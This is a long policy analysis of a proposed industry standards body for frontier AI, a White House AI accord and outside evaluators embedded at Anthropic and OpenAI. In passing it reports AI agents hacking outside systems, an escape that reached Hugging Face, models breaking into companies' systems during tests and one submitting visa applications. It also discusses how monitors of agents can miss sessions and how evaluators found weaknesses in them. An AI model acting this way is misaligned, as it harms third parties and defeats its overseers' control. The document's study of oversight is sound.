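On 24 September The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies were going ahead with the body without government oversight and hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027. They planned to call it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). The report relied on unnamed people familiar with the plan.

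According to Stan's (2026) summary, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, the companies first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration. A summary by 李, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, blamed this on public opposition from Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government got further involved.

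In July, OpenAI wanted the government to lead. Eight weeks later, on 9 September, Lehane (2026) promised in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that the company would work on industry standards "with or without government support". He said these standards would complement, not replace, the mandatory federal rules that OpenAI was also asking Congress to pass. According to Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been discussing AI safety and risks*, Altman told employees that the companies could not rely on the US government to lead the effort.

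The change weakens the plan more than the companies' wording suggests. FINRA's predecessor escaped some antitrust claims because the SEC supervised it, but a private group of competitors has no such protection. Lehane said the three companies needed no antitrust waiver to coordinate on safety, whereas Anthropic had proposed a limited one. He may well be right about shared test methods. But Hassabis also wanted the body to be able to coordinate a slowdown, and three rivals agreeing to hold back their products is much closer to what antitrust law forbids. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026), a bipartisan pair of senators had a bill in September that would give AI companies a narrow exemption for sharing information about certain dangers, which is different from agreeing to slow down.

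### Does SAFA exist?

OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Lehane said the talks had been going on for several weeks, while an OpenAI spokesperson dated them back to Hassabis's essay in July. On 12 September, Hassabis had reminded people on X of "our proposal for an industry-wide standards body". Anthropic and Google DeepMind did not immediately respond when Bloomberg asked about the talks. The companies announced no launch, members, rulebook or penalties in these statements, and there was no sign of a launch by early December.

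The rest comes from reports that rely on unnamed sources and disagree in places. ETV Bharat wrote that the companies had already approached Sriram Krishnan, a former White House AI adviser, to be chief executive. 李 wrote that Krishnan was one of several candidates for the leading posts, along with former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice, and that the working group had not yet contacted everyone on its list. Both reports named Arati Prabhakar, who directed the White House science office under Biden, as a candidate.

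The candidates for scientific adviser would know the subject well but might not look independent. One, Beth Barnes, founded METR, which evaluates models from some of the companies SAFA would cover. Another, Paul Christiano, sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation and advises CAISI, the government's testing centre.

According to 李, SAFA would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting safety incidents, spell out how companies should carry out their earlier voluntary promises, and accredit auditors. Guidance on the promises is especially needed because nobody ever defined what keeping the White House pledges meant. Accreditation may come late, though. Signatories of the White House Accord, which the three companies signed five days after the report on SAFA, aim to hire an outside auditor by 31 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers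 of AI accord on Thursday*.

The working group had not decided who would belong to SAFA, whether it would test models itself, or how it would divide the work with CAISI. 李 reported that the first round of assessments would probably not include Meta or many developers of open models, though SAFA's standards might apply to them later if their models became capable enough. Stan noted that the plan included no enforcement powers.

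| | FINRA | Google's FARO | Hassabis's body | SAFA, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Must companies join? | Yes, by law | Yes, if they have built a frontier model | Not at first | Undecided |
| Government supervisor | SEC | A federal agency with a veto | Federal oversight, agency unnamed | None |
| Who checks | FINRA's own examiners | Independent auditors | The body, with government laboratories | Undecided |
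| Penalties | Fines, suspension, expulsion | Not specified | None at first; later no US release without a pass | Not set out |

Hassabis gave up running Google's AI work in August and said he would spend more time on policy. On 4 December he was the most prominent technology figure to back the Dumfries House Principles, which King Charles launched at Buckingham Palace with executives from OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies present. The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026) reported that the principles aren't designed to shape a future system of regulation.

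### Speed and expertise

Supporters of an industry body can point to the weakness of CAISI, the government's testing centre. Its director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months. The administration had already removed its original choice for the job, Colin Burns, because he had once worked for Anthropic. People in the industry told The Information that CAISI lacked the expertise and money to examine the newest models properly. An industry body could pay market salaries, and Google thought the body's staff could also get security clearances. The companies would cover the cost, which Kahn expected to appeal to the White House.

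A private body can also change its tests without going through a legislature. Claims Journal described the odds of Congress passing any of the pending AI proposals before the end of 2026 as slim. A voluntary first phase also has some merit, because a badly designed test does less damage if developers can ignore its results while the testers fix it.

These are good reasons to have such a body, but not to leave out the supervisor. FINRA pays its own staff and writes its own rules under SEC oversight, and Google's June design would have let the new body do the same, subject to a federal veto. Congress could also strengthen CAISI, as OpenAI recommended in July. The argument that does support SAFA as it stands is that the federal version had stalled, and a weak body may be better than none while Congress decides.

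Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, argued that international standards bodies in finance worked because countries that ignored them faced real consequences, and that without them "the outcome is only a suggestion". He added that a process limited to the companies would let governments look as though they were acting. According to 李, a person who had been involved in the Frontier Model Forum's work made a similar complaint about SAFA, saying that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to worries about risk by creating a new organisation, which doesn't necessarily solve the problem.

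### Capture and entrenchment

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator comes to serve the companies it regulates. An AI standards body would be at risk of this from the start because it would depend on the companies for money and, at first, for help writing the tests. Hassabis partly anticipated this. He wanted independent technical experts on the board, told Axios that they and other outsiders should hold a majority, and wanted the body to develop its own secret tests so that companies could not train their models to pass them.

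If three companies fund SAFA equally and one leaves over a harsh finding, the body loses a third of its income and the company loses only its membership. A broker that leaves FINRA has to stop dealing with the public. Compulsory membership therefore brings in reluctant firms and also allows the body to anger a firm that funds it. By this measure, SAFA would be more exposed to pressure from its funders than FINRA, which already struggles with it.

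Other critics worry more about harm to competitors than about leniency. In September, Aidan Gomez, head of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the dominant American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He agreed that AI needs guardrails but asked who would write them and whose interests they would protect. Axios noted that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts to get through a complicated certification process, which would be much harder for start-ups and open-source developers. Gomez has an interest in making this argument because he runs a smaller rival to those companies, but the point about the burden on smaller developers is sound.

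Hassabis's answer was to exempt every model below the frontier, including those from start-ups and universities. That protects small companies until they build a model good enough to compete. Then they face the same tests as Google. Whoever sets the threshold has a large influence over when that happens.

A voluntary SAFA could do little harm to a rival, because a company could ignore it and keep selling. It would become a barrier only if large customers, insurers or governments began asking for its approval. Google hoped for something similar, with other countries automatically accepting any FARO-approved model. Demand for SAFA's approval would also give it the power over its members that Wheeler found missing. SAFA can therefore hardly become strong enough to restrain Google, OpenAI and Anthropic without also becoming strong enough to hold back Cohere. Without a government supervisor, Cohere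 could appeal only to the courts.

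## The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On 29 September 2026 the three companies behind SAFA signed a different document at the White House, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed it, as did OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and President Trump. The accord is one page of text followed by a page of signatures. According to The Free Press Journal's *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*, "Super Intelligence" is the administration's new name for all AI and appears only in the accord's title.

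The accord came out of a lunch with nearly two dozen technology executives. Eastland, in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*, described the pressure on the administration. OpenAI's agents had hacked outside systems, including an Australian government website, and former employees of AI companies were calling the technology an existential threat. Elections were five weeks away, and more than seven in ten voters in a Quinnipiac poll preferred candidates who backed stricter rules. Eastland wrote that the accord was an attempt to sidestep new government rules.

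Five of the six companies had already signed the White House pledges of 2023. The sixth, xAI, got the lowest grade of the American companies in the Future of Life Institute's July index, so its signature probably added the most. Microsoft, Amazon and Palantir had signed in 2023 but did not sign this time, although Microsoft's Satya Nadella, Amazon's founder Jeff Bezos and Palantir's Alex Karp attended the meeting, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

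### Four layers of checks

Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* and The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quoted the text at length. It sets out four "layers of controls and audits" for each company:

1. Internal controls that monitor what models can do, and whether they behave as intended, during training and deployment. The controls should cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
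2. An internal team that makes sure the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from everyone in the first three layers and makes sure the company deals with what they find.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices.

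Banks, manufacturers and healthcare companies already rely on similar outside checks. The National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* explained that managers should not be the only judges of whether their own controls work. The design also has an advantage over a detailed statute, because an outside assessor can evaluate whatever safeguards a company is using that year.

In the accord's second and third layers, the assessor tests whether controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what it intends. Suppose a developer builds a monitor that reads one in every hundred sessions in which its agents work unsupervised. If an auditor finds that the monitor reads that share and raises the alarm when it should, the developer passes, even though nobody reads the other ninety-nine. To call that inadequate, the auditor would need a standard from outside the company, which the accord does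 not supply. Under SB 53, the Attorney General can at least sue a company that departs from its own framework.

The clause on hacking is the most concrete part of the text and looks like a response to the summer's incidents. But it describes what the controls are for and does not guarantee a result. After another escape like the one that reached Hugging Face, a company could say that it had robust controls, which failed and were then repaired. To show a breach, a critic would have to prove that the controls had not been "robust", which the signatories did not define.

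The accord also leaves out the promise to stop that all six companies made in Seoul. After a bad finding, a company only has to fix the problem. It has no deadline and can release the model in the meantime.

The signatories also did not explain what they meant by "independent", which they applied to both the auditor and the board committee. A company can choose its auditor, pay it and replace it after a harsh report. Directors can also be replaced. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg controls a majority of the shareholder votes, so he can decide who sits on the board from which the committee is drawn.

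### "Should" and "committed"

Most of the accord is about what companies in general ought to do. It opens with the belief that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", and Eastland noted that the four layers are things companies "should" implement. Someone can sincerely think that every developer should have an auditor and still not hire one. The signatories make their promise near the end, where they write that "each of our companies are committed to doing this", whether or not anyone requires it.

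In the accord, "committed" is better read as a promise to act than as a general statement of intent, though the word can mean either. The words "regardless of whether this is required" would make little sense unless the companies meant to act without a law, and the document's subtitle is "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Zuckerberg also read it this way, writing on X that the leaders "have committed to implementing" the controls and audits. The accord is therefore a voluntary commitment by its six signatories and advice to other frontier developers, including Microsoft and Amazon.

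The accord's opening sentence is close to Meta's argument against SAFA, that each developer should take responsibility for its own products. The regular meetings on standards are closer to what Google, OpenAI and Anthropic wanted. The text includes part of each position, which may be why both camps could sign it.

The signatories were more careful about legislation, writing that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time. This does not oblige any of them to support a particular law or to refrain from lobbying against one. An AI bill stalled in the Senate on the day they signed.

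### "Morally binding"

Trump told reporters the accord was "morally binding" and "almost like a constitution". He also praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing", according to AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*. He was right in that any sincere promise is morally binding, but the phrase implies that nobody can enforce the accord in court. Asked why the rules weren't tougher, he said the chief executives "love" America, The Free Press Journal reported. His signature did not commit the government to anything, such as testing models or paying for audits.

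Zuckerberg called the accord "a significant positive step" that should give people more confidence in the technology, and a starting point for industry-wide standards. Dario Amodei of Anthropic was less enthusiastic. He said on the day that the risks were "very real" and that how to address them was "still under discussion", which suggests he did not think the accord had settled the matter.

Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." According to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), Newsweek objected that AI cannot grasp morality, and that "morality" is perhaps the last word one would associate with American boardrooms. The first objection fails because the promise binds companies, not their models. The second is a reason to check on the companies, which the accord does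 only through people the companies appoint.

AP also quoted academics with differing views of the accord. Shri Narayanan, an engineer at the University of Southern California, thought it balanced regulation with the freedom to innovate, including in safety. His colleague Robin Jia was sceptical of putting "so much faith in self-policing" and pointed to the recent hacking incidents, whose consequences he expected to grow as models improve. Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center, a research centre on technology and society, argued that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks. A voluntary accord allows for all three measures but does not bring them about.

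Another criticism is that the accord committed some signatories to little that was new. AP noted that the companies were already taking some of the steps or had promised to. Anthropic and OpenAI had each committed to independent evaluators before the lunch, and evaluators have since begun working inside both companies. The accord probably means more change for xAI, Meta and Nvidia.

The accord may have changed the administration's position more than the companies'. Eastland reported that officials had distrusted the groups best placed to examine AI models, partly because many of their staff have ties to effective altruism, a movement whose supporters generally favour slowing AI down. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, had called outside assessments "pseudoscience", and he was at the lunch where the president endorsed them. Officials will now find it harder to dismiss such assessments.

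### A task force without legal powers

At the signing, Trump suggested a committee of about ten people to "watch over the whole enterprise". On 4 October he named the leaders of what he called the Super Intelligence Force. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it, and Emil Michael, Scott Kupor and Andrew Ferguson are vice-chairs. According to *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026), the force has no statutory authority, so no law gives it the power to demand documents from the companies or punish them.

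The task force soon asked for more than the accord, which does not require companies to report incidents to anyone outside. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) cites a State Department spokesman as saying that the task force's first "action" followed an incident in which a model that Anthropic was testing submitted visa applications. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that by mid-October the task force had told developers to report incidents and had warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated".

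The warning had some force. The task force cannot fine anyone, but in June the Commerce Department had used export controls to make Anthropic switch off two models overnight. A company that displeases the White House has reason to worry about what other agencies might do, whether or not it has broken the accord.

### The dates agreed on 3 December

The accord had no deadlines. On 3 December the task force met representatives of the six companies, and that evening the White House published dates on one of its X accounts. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists five steps. The verbs in the table come from the statement as reported by CNA and by the Russian state outlet Sputnik in *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026). The last column is an assessment of whether an outsider could tell that a company had missed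 the date.

| Date | Step | Verb | Could outsiders see a miss? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Agreed | Only if the company is asked and answers |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | Agreed | Probably, since the auditor is either named or not |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical controls | Agreed | Yes |
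| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for the controls in place | Committed | Not unless the company publishes them |
| 31 January 2027 | Hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance | "Will aim to" | Not unless the company reports the meeting |

The accord's firmest wording applies to standards that each company will write for itself, and its softest applies to the board review. Because the review is only an aim, a company whose committee has not met by 31 January will not have broken a promise.

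The statement sets no common date for the controls, which are the only layer that acts directly on a model. The companies must announce by 31 December when they will have them, so a company could comply with a timeline that runs for years.

The steps are also in an awkward order. Auditors could start work a month before the minimum standards exist. The committees are supposed to review compliance by the same day the standards are due, so the rules may be only a few days old when they do. They may also have no audit to read because, as Stan pointed out, the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

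The statement also gives the auditor a different job. The accord has an outsider assess whether the company's controls work, while the statement has the company hire an auditor "to monitor model safety", which could mean testing the models themselves. That would be a bigger and perhaps more useful job, but a short post on X is weak evidence that the companies agreed to it. It is also unclear whether the evaluators already inside Anthropic and OpenAI count as their auditors. In the days after the meeting, there was no sign that any of the six companies had named an auditor for this role.

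### Six questions for the accord

The companies will write most of the rules. The one-page text lets each developer decide what its controls contain, and the "minimum internal standards" are internal to each company, so the six companies could set different minimums. They may eventually agree on common standards at their regular meetings or through SAFA.

The duties are more specific than they were in September, but a large gap remains in what they cover. The accord applies to frontier models but does not define them, so a company can decide for itself whether a cheaper model or one it uses only internally needs the four layers.

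The accord provides for better checking than the White House pledges of 2023, which named no one to verify them. An outside assessor who finds a broken control must now be able to report it to the board committee. But the assessor examines only the controls, and only the company's own directors have the job of checking whether it has kept the accord as a whole. The task force can ask, and has reason to, because its report on the risks and opportunities of AI is due 120 days after it was set up, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). That puts the report in February 2027, soon after the last of the companies' dates.

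The public gets the least from the accord. The signatories wrote that the four layers would give the public confidence that the technology works as intended, but the auditors' findings go to the board committee, and no company has to publish even a summary. In the 2023 pledges, the companies had at least promised public reports on new models.

The National Law Review noted that the accord imposes no penalties for a breach, puts no federal agency in charge of compliance and sets up no certification process. The accord also sets no qualifications for auditors, so a company could hire a firm with no AI experience.

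Leaving would also be easy, because the text sets no minimum term or withdrawal procedure. A company could stop following it without telling anyone. The December dates make that slightly harder. The companies agreed on them with each other and with officials, so one that wanted to postpone would have to explain why to the others and to the White House.

Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quoted Semafor's view that the December meeting "adds heft to the agreement". It does, mainly because of the auditor and the roadmap. In September, no journalist could have shown that a signatory was late. From 1 January 2027, a journalist can ask each of the six who its auditor is and where it has published its roadmap, and a company with no answer will have missed a date it agreed to. The Seoul deadline similarly let METR list the companies that had missed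 it, but nobody can draw up such a list of companies whose auditors found something wrong.

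## Outside evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic and OpenAI had let outside evaluators into their offices before the White House set dates for hiring auditors. The idea came from a September essay by Dario Amodei, who wanted the whole industry to slow down. A slowdown works only if each company can tell that the others are keeping to it, so he promised to give a team of outsiders access like an employee's. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes the evaluators' job as assessing how the company operates, finding its blind spots and verifying that it keeps its safety commitments. This promise goes further than most outside testing, which looks only at models.

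### Six METR staff at Anthropic

The first team came from METR, the nonprofit that had kept the list of missing safety frameworks after Seoul. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that METR's access had begun. Six METR employees have desks, company laptops and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessors. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reported that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the evaluators as they would with a colleague working on alignment.

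Anthropic withholds customer data, privileged communications with its lawyers and the architecture of its models from outside evaluators. It fears the architecture could leak because evaluators may also work for its competitors, but it says it will generally try to share such details when the stakes justify it.

METR can publish its conclusions about risks, incidents and Anthropic's practices, and Anthropic cannot veto them. Anthropic can insist on redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance. If METR thinks the redactions go too far, it can say so publicly without revealing the redacted material. In return, the six work under binding agreements and do not share their findings even with METR colleagues who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects.

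Only METR has these rights. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, Anthropic sorts its evaluators into three tiers. Those in the lowest tier, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need the company's permission to publish. Those in the middle tier see more and can publish without permission. When a lowest-tier evaluator publishes a favourable review, Anthropic could have blocked an unfavourable one.

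Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks, but admits that the parallel is imperfect. The main difference is that a bank examiner works for an agency that can order the bank to change, whereas METR's team can only write about what it finds. The team also has only six people. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that such a team would spend most of its time just keeping up with the documents, though he still preferred the arrangement to nothing.

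### Four assessors at OpenAI

Sam Altman had answered Amodei's essay by promising that OpenAI would do the same. On 16 November, the day California sued the company, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations that would work inside it. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* set out their tasks:

- Apollo Research will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice.
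- METR will assess alignment and monitoring, concentrating on OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward).
- Transluce will look for gaps in the alignment tests that OpenAI runs late in training.
- Goodfire will study the inner workings of models during training and help to fix faults.

Goodfire is more a contractor than an evaluator, since its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, although it will also publish. The other three have real questions to investigate, but METR will do less than it proposed. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* describes three kinds of assessment. OpenAI's announcement covers the first two, on alignment and on control of the company's internal agents, but not the third, on how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent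 at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI also acknowledged in a footnote that METR's alignment work would be narrower than METR had proposed.

| | METR at Anthropic | The assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Size and length | Six people; Amodei promised "ongoing" access | Apollo has six people for four months; Transluce has six weeks |
| Conversations with staff | Anthropic encourages them | Mostly limited to staff OpenAI has approved |
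| What the company can withhold | Customer data, legal advice, model architecture | From Apollo, information that raises technical, security or intellectual property problems |
| Publication | No veto; redactions in narrow categories | Assessors publish independently; OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay |

The limits on talking to staff may matter most. If an employee who is not on OpenAI's approved list approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve the company before discussing anything substantive. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that evaluators learn from staff what they are missing, but that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees at all and none could read the company's internal Slack messages.

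OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such work, that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Standards are indeed lacking, as Anthropic has also said, but that doesn't explain why OpenAI's version is so much narrower than Anthropic's, which came out a month earlier.

OpenAI presented the programme as part of keeping its promises under the White House Accord. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thought that plausible but noticed that the company did not mention Altman's September pledge, which was more demanding. He praised the choice of assessors and hoped the pilot would lead OpenAI to keep the full pledge. So far, OpenAI has probably met the accord's requirements on outside assessment but not Altman's pledge.

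### Who pays and who can end it

METR takes no payment for this work. Donations fund the organization. According to METR's *Updates*, it raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. It does accept access to models and free use of them from the companies it studies.

That access is valuable to METR. It did twelve of the fifteen model evaluations on its list in partnership with a developer. It did the other three alone, on Chinese models from DeepSeek and Qwen, whose weights anyone can download. An evaluator that offends OpenAI or Anthropic therefore risks losing the chance to examine their unreleased models, even if it loses no money.

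Other evaluators do take the companies' money. Anthropic pays the consultancy Accenture to evaluate it, and each expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up the field. Under Anthropic's own criteria, an evaluator should not depend on the company financially. Accenture could survive losing Anthropic as a client, but a billion-dollar plan gives its managers a reason to keep Anthropic happy. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reported that Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better. OpenAI paid the assessors in its earlier testing programme with money or subsidised computing, according to the marketing firm Stan Ventures, and said the payment never depended on the result.

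Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argued that METR has no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke, and that its staff are too close to the people they examine. METR has disclosed that some of its employees have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges was writing before Anthropic published its terms. METR's freedom to publish partly answers the complaint, since it could at least announce that Anthropic had ended its access. But no law obliges Anthropic to admit METR, so Anthropic can presumably end the arrangement, or let it lapse, whenever its contract allows.

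Apollo's assessment at OpenAI will end after four months and Transluce's after six weeks unless OpenAI renews them, so the company can let either one lapse without appearing to punish the evaluator for a harsh report.

### What the evaluators have found

The main public results so far come from earlier and more limited agreements. They show what outsiders can do with partial access.

Having to hand over evidence to METR made Anthropic look at it more carefully. In July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of its cybersecurity tests and disclosed three cases in which Claude models had got into outside companies' systems. In August, while assembling transcripts for METR, it noticed a batch that the search had missed and found a fourth case there, before METR had read anything. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company then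 scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

The investigation of the Hugging Face attack showed these limits. Two METR staff and a researcher from another nonprofit had only two days at OpenAI at first, and six in total. They had so much material that they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it, and they warned that the agents had much worse judgement than human researchers. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI, called the result incomplete. It was, but Tomek Korbak, then at OpenAI, credited the investigation with revealing the scale of the incident. METR also tested the systems that the two companies use to monitor their own agents. It spent three weeks on each, the second time with a researcher from Redwood Research, and found new vulnerabilities in both.

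METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports have been fairly tough. In May, METR (2026) concluded that the company's February report did not adequately support its argument about the risks of automating AI research, and Anthropic was expected to revise the text. In October, METR reviewed the August report's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to do such harm, and gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training.

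They also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have revealed a higher risk if there had been one. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Jurkovic and colleagues, not the six embedded staff, wrote this review. They worked only from Anthropic's internal report, under an older agreement that let the company veto publication or redact any part. Anthropic redacted nothing, and after it commented, METR changed some wording and clarified its methods but kept its conclusions.

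Models that are safe mainly because they are weak may not stay safe as they improve. METR's next assessment, which took eleven weeks, examined how fast models were improving. The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reported that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had been rising about 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI.

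The result bears on Anthropic's remaining promise to delay its most capable models, which can apply once AI has dramatically accelerated AI progress. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that they had crossed an early-warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further, saying that on her reading the models had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in Anthropic's policy (quoted in Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*).

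Anthropic still decides whether a threshold has been crossed, but it must now do so alongside a published second opinion, which the 2023 version of its policy did not guarantee. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the August report told the public that the speed-up was "not yet by a factor of 2", while the private version gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Nothing Anthropic published was false, and only someone who had seen both versions could have raised this objection.

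### Good news and bad news

When a company can veto an outside evaluator's reviews, a favourable review reveals little, because careful and careless companies alike would let it appear. Suppose an evaluator writes six favourable and four critical reviews of a company, and the company blocks three of the critical ones. The public then sees six favourable reviews out of seven. The critical review that does appear is more informative. A company that cared only about its image would have blocked it, so by letting it through the company accepts some damage to its image in order to have outside checks.

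By that reasoning, the October review is better evidence of Anthropic's commitment than praise from METR would have been. It didn't hurt the company badly, since METR still judged the overall risk to be low, and a little criticism makes the rest of the review more believable. November's finding may have done even less harm. Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, and investors may like to hear that its models are improving twice as fast, even though that worries safety researchers.

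A company that gives up its veto in advance, as Anthropic has done for the embedded team, makes a bigger commitment than one that approves a single critical report, because it accepts findings that nobody has seen yet. After that, a critical report is weaker evidence of the company's goodwill and stronger evidence of the evaluator's independence.

A company that cannot veto an evaluator's conclusions can still withhold the evidence behind them. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could freely share their main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote that "we redacted a lot" and accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*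 (2026). He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would help others go faster, which would increase the risk that worried METR.

That is a good argument, but Anthropic could make it about almost anything to do with its research. The safeguard is that METR could disclose the redactions and list the kinds of evidence affected, so readers know how far they are relying on its judgement. METR had used a similar remedy before, in a review of OpenAI's testing methods. METR (2025) removed a reference to an earlier draft at OpenAI's request and disclosed the removal in a footnote.

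### The dismissals at OpenAI

In early October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been its main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation. *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (The Indian Express, 2026) quotes posts in which he wrote that the company told him the reason was how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added. He believed the real reason was his warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor what its AI agents think.

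Balesni said OpenAI had told him that he talked too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied. The researchers wrote in their letter that he had been careful to remove sensitive details before sharing material, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. Wang warned remaining staff that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside groups could be fired next.

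OpenAI's research leaders gave a different account. In a statement quoted by Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, they said an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and a breach of trust beyond what the letter described. They said the firings had nothing to do with raising safety concerns, and that the company had never dismissed anyone for doing so.

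Outsiders cannot tell who is right, because OpenAI has not said what the three disclosed or to whom. A company that gives evaluators access needs rules about confidential material, and if the researchers broke them, dismissal could be fair. Employers also commonly decline to discuss individual cases. Korbak feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext to pull back from METR. OpenAI has not simply pulled back, since METR published its tests of OpenAI's monitoring system two weeks later and signed a new agreement in November.

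Whoever is right, other employees know that a colleague whose job included talking to an evaluator lost that job and says the talking was the reason. If they don't know what he did wrong, their safest course is to tell evaluators as little as possible. OpenAI's list of approved contacts partly solves this, since people on it have written permission to talk. But everyone else is worse off, because they now have to go through the company to approach Apollo about anything substantive.

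SB 53's protection for whistleblowers probably offers little help here, because it covers reports to the authorities, and METR and Apollo are not authorities.

### What the law does for financial auditors

Financial auditing shows that a company can pay its own examiner without making the examination worthless. American companies listed on a stock exchange choose and pay their auditors, but the law requires the audit, and the auditor judges the accounts against standards that the company did not write.

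The arrangement failed badly at the energy company Enron. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned $52 million from Enron in 2000, more than half of it for work other than the audit, and approved accounts that hid enormous debts. After Enron collapsed, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which bars auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to companies they audit and requires a committee of independent directors to choose the auditor. The Act also set up a public board to inspect audit firms and made it illegal for executives to mislead their company's auditor. Even under these rules, auditors have missed large frauds.

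Compared with this, the AI arrangements are strongest on access. METR's staff at Anthropic may see more of the company's daily work than many auditors do, and they can publish far more than an auditor's standard opinion, but they have no legal right to do either. Executives who misled them might break SB 53's ban on misleading statements if the falsehood reached the public, but no law covers what executives tell METR's staff in private.

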